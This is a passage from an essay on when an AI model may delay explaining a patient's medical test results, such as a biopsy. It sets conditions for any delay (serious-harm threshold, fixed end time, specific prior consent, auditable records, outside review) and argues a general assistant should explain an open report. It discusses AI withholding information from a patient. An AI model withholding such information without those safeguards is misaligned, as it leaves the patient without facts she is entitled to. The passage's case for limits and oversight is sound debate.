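A sensible minimum for serious harm is danger to life or physical safety, as in the US rule. If distress were enough, an assistant could withhold almost any bad news. A missed appointment is harder to classify. It could endanger a patient's life if it delayed cancer treatment for months, but would be much less dangerous if the clinic phoned and rebooked her for the following week. A clinic can usually reduce the danger by following up missed appointments, without hiding why the appointment matters.

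A delay should have a set end time and a named person who will talk to the patient, and it should end even if that person forgets. If the hospital tells a patient that her doctor will call at nine and nobody has called by ten, the assistant should offer to explain the report. Otherwise, one night's delay at a busy clinic could become several weeks, as nearly happened with the 21-day hold at Collins-Gould's hospital. A general assistant can suggest that she phone the clinic, but it can't promise that anyone will answer.

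Admitting that something is being held back creates the hardest problem. If the assistant does this only when the news is bad, she can infer that the news is bad, just as she could if it asked whether she wanted to know only in those cases. She then spends the night afraid without knowing the facts, which may be worse than hearing the explanation or hearing nothing.

The hospital could avoid this by holding back the explanation of every biopsy until a doctor calls. If one biopsy in five points to cancer, four people with good news would wait for each person with bad news. This policy needs no forecast, because everyone gets the same treatment. The hospital could still use forecasts if it made them before the result existed, for example by offering a doctor's call to patients who seemed likely to take bad news hard. The offer would then reveal nothing about the result, although a patient might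 not like being classed as fragile.

Either way, the hospital would delay only the assistant's explanation. The US rule would still generally require the hospital to release the report, so a patient who wanted to know could open it and ask someone else.

The record should include the forecast for each option, the replies the assistant considered, what it told the patient and when the delay ended. The patient should be able to read the record afterwards. Someone who doesn't work for the developer should review a sample of these cases and, for comparison, some in which the assistant told the patient everything. Anderson and colleagues also want developers to test each new version on the same scenarios and publish whether it has become "more withholding", which could reveal a change that no single patient would notice.

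Prior consent does more than the other conditions to answer the objection that the decision belongs to her. It has to be specific, such as "please don't explain my biopsy before my doctor calls". Accepting a company's terms of service doesn't count. Hospitals seldom let patients choose when they get their results, and in the 2024 survey analysed in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, 19% of patients with recent results didn't know whether they'd had a choice.

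The patient should also be able to change her mind. If she asked the hospital's assistant last week to wait, and tonight she asks what the report means, it could remind her of her earlier choice and ask whether she still wants to wait. If she says no, it should explain the report. A patient might conceivably ask the assistant to ignore her later requests, as Odysseus asked his crew to do, but the assistant should not assume that she has. Someone who thinks every question deserves an answer could accept this arrangement, because the patient can get the answer as soon as she insists.

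The general assistant meets almost none of these conditions, so its forecast should not stop it from explaining the report. It can still use the forecast to choose its words, to ask whether she has someone with her, and to give her questions for the doctor. The report is already open on her screen, so refusing to explain it might only leave her to interpret it alone. In the same survey, 58% of patients with recent results had seen them online before hearing from a provider, and only 66% of those said they understood them well or very well. Among the patients least comfortable with technology, 53% said they understood them that well.
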